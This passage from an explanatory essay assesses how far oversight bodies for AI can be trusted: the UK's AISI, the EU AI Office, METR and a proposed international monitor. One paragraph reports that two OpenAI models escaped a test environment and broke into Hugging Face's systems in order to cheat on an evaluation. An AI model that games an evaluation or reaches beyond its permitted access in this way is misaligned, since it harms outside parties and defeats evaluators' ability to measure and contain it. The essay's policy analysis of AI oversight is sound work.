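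AISI has more influence with its own government. On 29 November its directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained "highly uncertain" (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, published the next day). According to The Straits Times, they also saw no reliable proof that current safety methods would work on more powerful systems.

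When Burnham presented the letter to the parliamentary committee, he set out four principles: human control, openness from developers, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. In the transcript published by Byrne, a committee member, he explained that verification could mean placing independent experts inside the companies. That would help with AISI's problem if the experts were guaranteed the right to stay, but the principles are a starting point for talks and are not binding.

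The letter is better evidence of AISI's influence than of its independence. Burnham told the committee that he had taken considerable advice before speaking, and that conversations with AI companies and other leaders had also pointed towards a change in his position. A warning about AI was therefore useful to him. Telling him that one of his four principles wouldn't work would have been a harder test of AISI's independence.

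On the evidence so far, people can reasonably trust AISI to measure the hacking ability of the models it receives and to report results that developers dislike, because it has done both. It is harder to say whether AISI can now run its most dangerous tests safely, because most of the evidence comes from AISI itself and the rest of the British government.

AISI has not necessarily examined every leading model. If it publishes nothing about a new one, the model may have passed, the results may be confidential, or AISI may never have received it. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, helpfully acknowledged that it had not had access to Anthropic's model. A public list of every model AISI has requested, with the date it arrived or the developer's refusal, would let people interpret the absence of published results.

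### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, so it doesn't depend on developers' voluntary cooperation. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to fix problems, and restrict a model's availability in the EU. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model there, wherever it is based.

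Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, and that refusing a request for information is itself an offence. The higher figure is the limit, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and a small developer up to €15 million. AISI has no comparable powers and can only repeat a request that a company refuses.

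The AI Office needs enough staff to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. In late September, the New York Times counted about 40 in the office's AI safety unit and found that it was still building the technical knowledge it needed. AISI has more than twice as many technical staff and no enforcement duties. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing and can buy outside expertise, as it does from METR. But it still needs enough of its own skilled staff to notice when an outside adviser is wrong.

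The office acted quickly, sending its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, 22 days after its powers took effect. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says that these were more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for those that could do the most widespread harm, had to answer extra questions. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he knows the requests well but sees them from the companies' side.

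Sending letters is only modest evidence of a strong regulator, because a weak one could send them too. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since gone further and questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Outsiders can't yet judge how fully the companies answered or what the office did about any evasive replies, though knowing this would be more informative.

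One of these incidents shows why early information matters. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on an evaluation. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament. He complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Most of those powers began only in August, after the break-in.

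The new powers may not fully solve that problem. According to the New York Times article, summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, it was unclear whether the AI Act covered the Hugging Face break-in because the Act generally exempts testing that companies do before a model's release. But Stan says that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Both could be right, since a power to examine a model differs from a rule about how its developer must test it. Still, the office's authority seems least certain before release, when AISI and METR do much of their work.

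Its place inside the European Commission has advantages and drawbacks. The Commission can take on companies that might intimidate a small national agency, and its officials don't work for any one member state. But it also has to weigh trade, investment and relations with the United States. The New York Times found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the AI Act's implementation, and that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to regulate more strongly. The EU has already postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into products. Those delays don't cover general-purpose models, but they show that economic worries can change the timetable.

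The AI Office, like Japan's old nuclear regulator, is part of a body with economic goals, but nobody has shown that it tolerates known dangers as that regulator did. A more likely problem is that the office's staff will find a violation and politicians will hesitate over the penalty. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, has already said that enforcement falls short of what he would like.

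Anyone can submit a complaint to the office, companies that build products on a model can report its provider, and people who work with providers can use a confidential whistleblowing tool. These channels could reveal what a company leaves out of its written answers. But they are checks on developers, and the office itself also needs oversight.

Some of that scrutiny comes from an advisory forum and a panel of scientists. The forum met on 16 November, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Its members elected one co-chair from a civil society group and one from an AI company, and the AI Office briefed them on enforcement. They also adopted their rules of procedure, so the forum has hardly begun its work. Companies can challenge fines in the EU's courts, which will test whether the office has enough evidence. Courts are less useful for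 finding cases the office should have brought but didn't.

For now, people can trust the AI Office to demand information from large developers, because it has the legal power and has used it. There is much less evidence that it could find a danger that a developer had missed or hidden. Outsiders also can't tell whether it would fine or restrict a powerful American company if the White House objected. Its reputation could probably change more in the next year than any other oversight body's.

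### Private evaluators

Private evaluators work outside government, so a minister can't rewrite their findings. But they depend on others for funding and for access to the models, and the same company may provide both.

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it needs their permission to test a model before release and sometimes to publish its findings.

Liam Byrne recently told the Prime Minister in Parliament that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. He didn't name the evaluator or describe what was missing. Some cuts may have protected secrets. But Anthropic removed nothing from METR's review of its risk report, so the amount cut from one review doesn't predict the amount cut from another. It would help if every edited report stated how much the company had cut and whether the evaluator thought the cuts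 changed the conclusions.

An evaluator also depends on a company's employees, who know where to look and which official answers are incomplete. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 raised the question of how freely employees can talk.

The researchers were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups about their dismissals, and OpenAI replied the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes OpenAI's statement that it had "parted ways" with them the previous week, after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no more detail about what they had done.

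ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also reports the researchers' account, which differs from OpenAI's. Korbak said the company told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

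Parts of both accounts could be true. Korbak's job may have included talking to METR, and he may still have told it something he should have kept private. A company is entitled to protect its security details and customers' data, even from an evaluator it has invited in. But "sensitive information" can also mean information that would embarrass the company. To choose between the accounts, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what OpenAI's agreement with METR allowed, and how the company had treated similar cases, none of which the public statements settle.

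The dismissals may affect METR's future work whichever account is right. The researchers fear that OpenAI's communications about the case have discouraged open disagreement on safety. Suppose an OpenAI employee notices a worrying result and isn't sure whether she is allowed to mention it to an evaluator. After seeing three colleagues lose their jobs, she may decide to say nothing. METR would then publish an honest report that omits the result, and neither METR nor its readers would know it was missing.

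METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in came out in late August, about a month before the dismissals, so the dismissals can't have frightened anyone into silence during that investigation. The risk is greater for later reports. METR could reduce it by agreeing with the company in advance, in writing, which subjects employees may discuss, and by promising to report any refusal. The company would have to promise not to punish anyone who kept to the agreement. Employees could also use the EU's whistleblowing tool, though they would have to trust the AI Office to keep their identities secret.

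The public has good reason to trust METR to measure the models it gets and to disclose the conditions it worked under, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can't tell how much a company's staff kept from METR, and often METR can't either. Outsiders also shouldn't assume that other private evaluators have the same safeguards. An unfamiliar evaluator should at least disclose who pays it, who can cancel its access, and who can change its reports.

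### The proposed international body

Finland and Norway are leading an effort to create an international body to monitor AI safety. According to Uuk's newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, 20 other countries have signed up and the EU supports the idea.

An international body could do work that national institutes find difficult. It could repeat a sample of their tests and say publicly when the results differed. It could collect accident reports from several countries, which would make patterns easier to notice. A minister would find it harder to suppress a finding that 22 governments would read. Small countries would gain the most, since few can afford their own team of testers.

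Getting access to models will probably be the hardest part for a new body. The leading developers are mostly American, and the US government opposes international regulation of AI. President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". If a White House request can interrupt an established arrangement with Britain, a new body without American support may have to work with public models and whatever its members can share. The signatories could instead make access a condition of selling models in their countries, but companies might then release some models there late or not at all.

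The founders would also have to decide who could block a report. If each government had a veto, reports might include only what the most cautious government would accept. Giving the scientists the final word would make the body more credible, but some governments might then hesitate to share secrets with it.

Other plans may overtake the Finnish and Norwegian proposal. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has pointed to talks in the G7 and called for closer cooperation between national AI safety organisations. Burnham wants an agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. For now, the proposal is a promise from governments, and nobody can rely on it to test a model.
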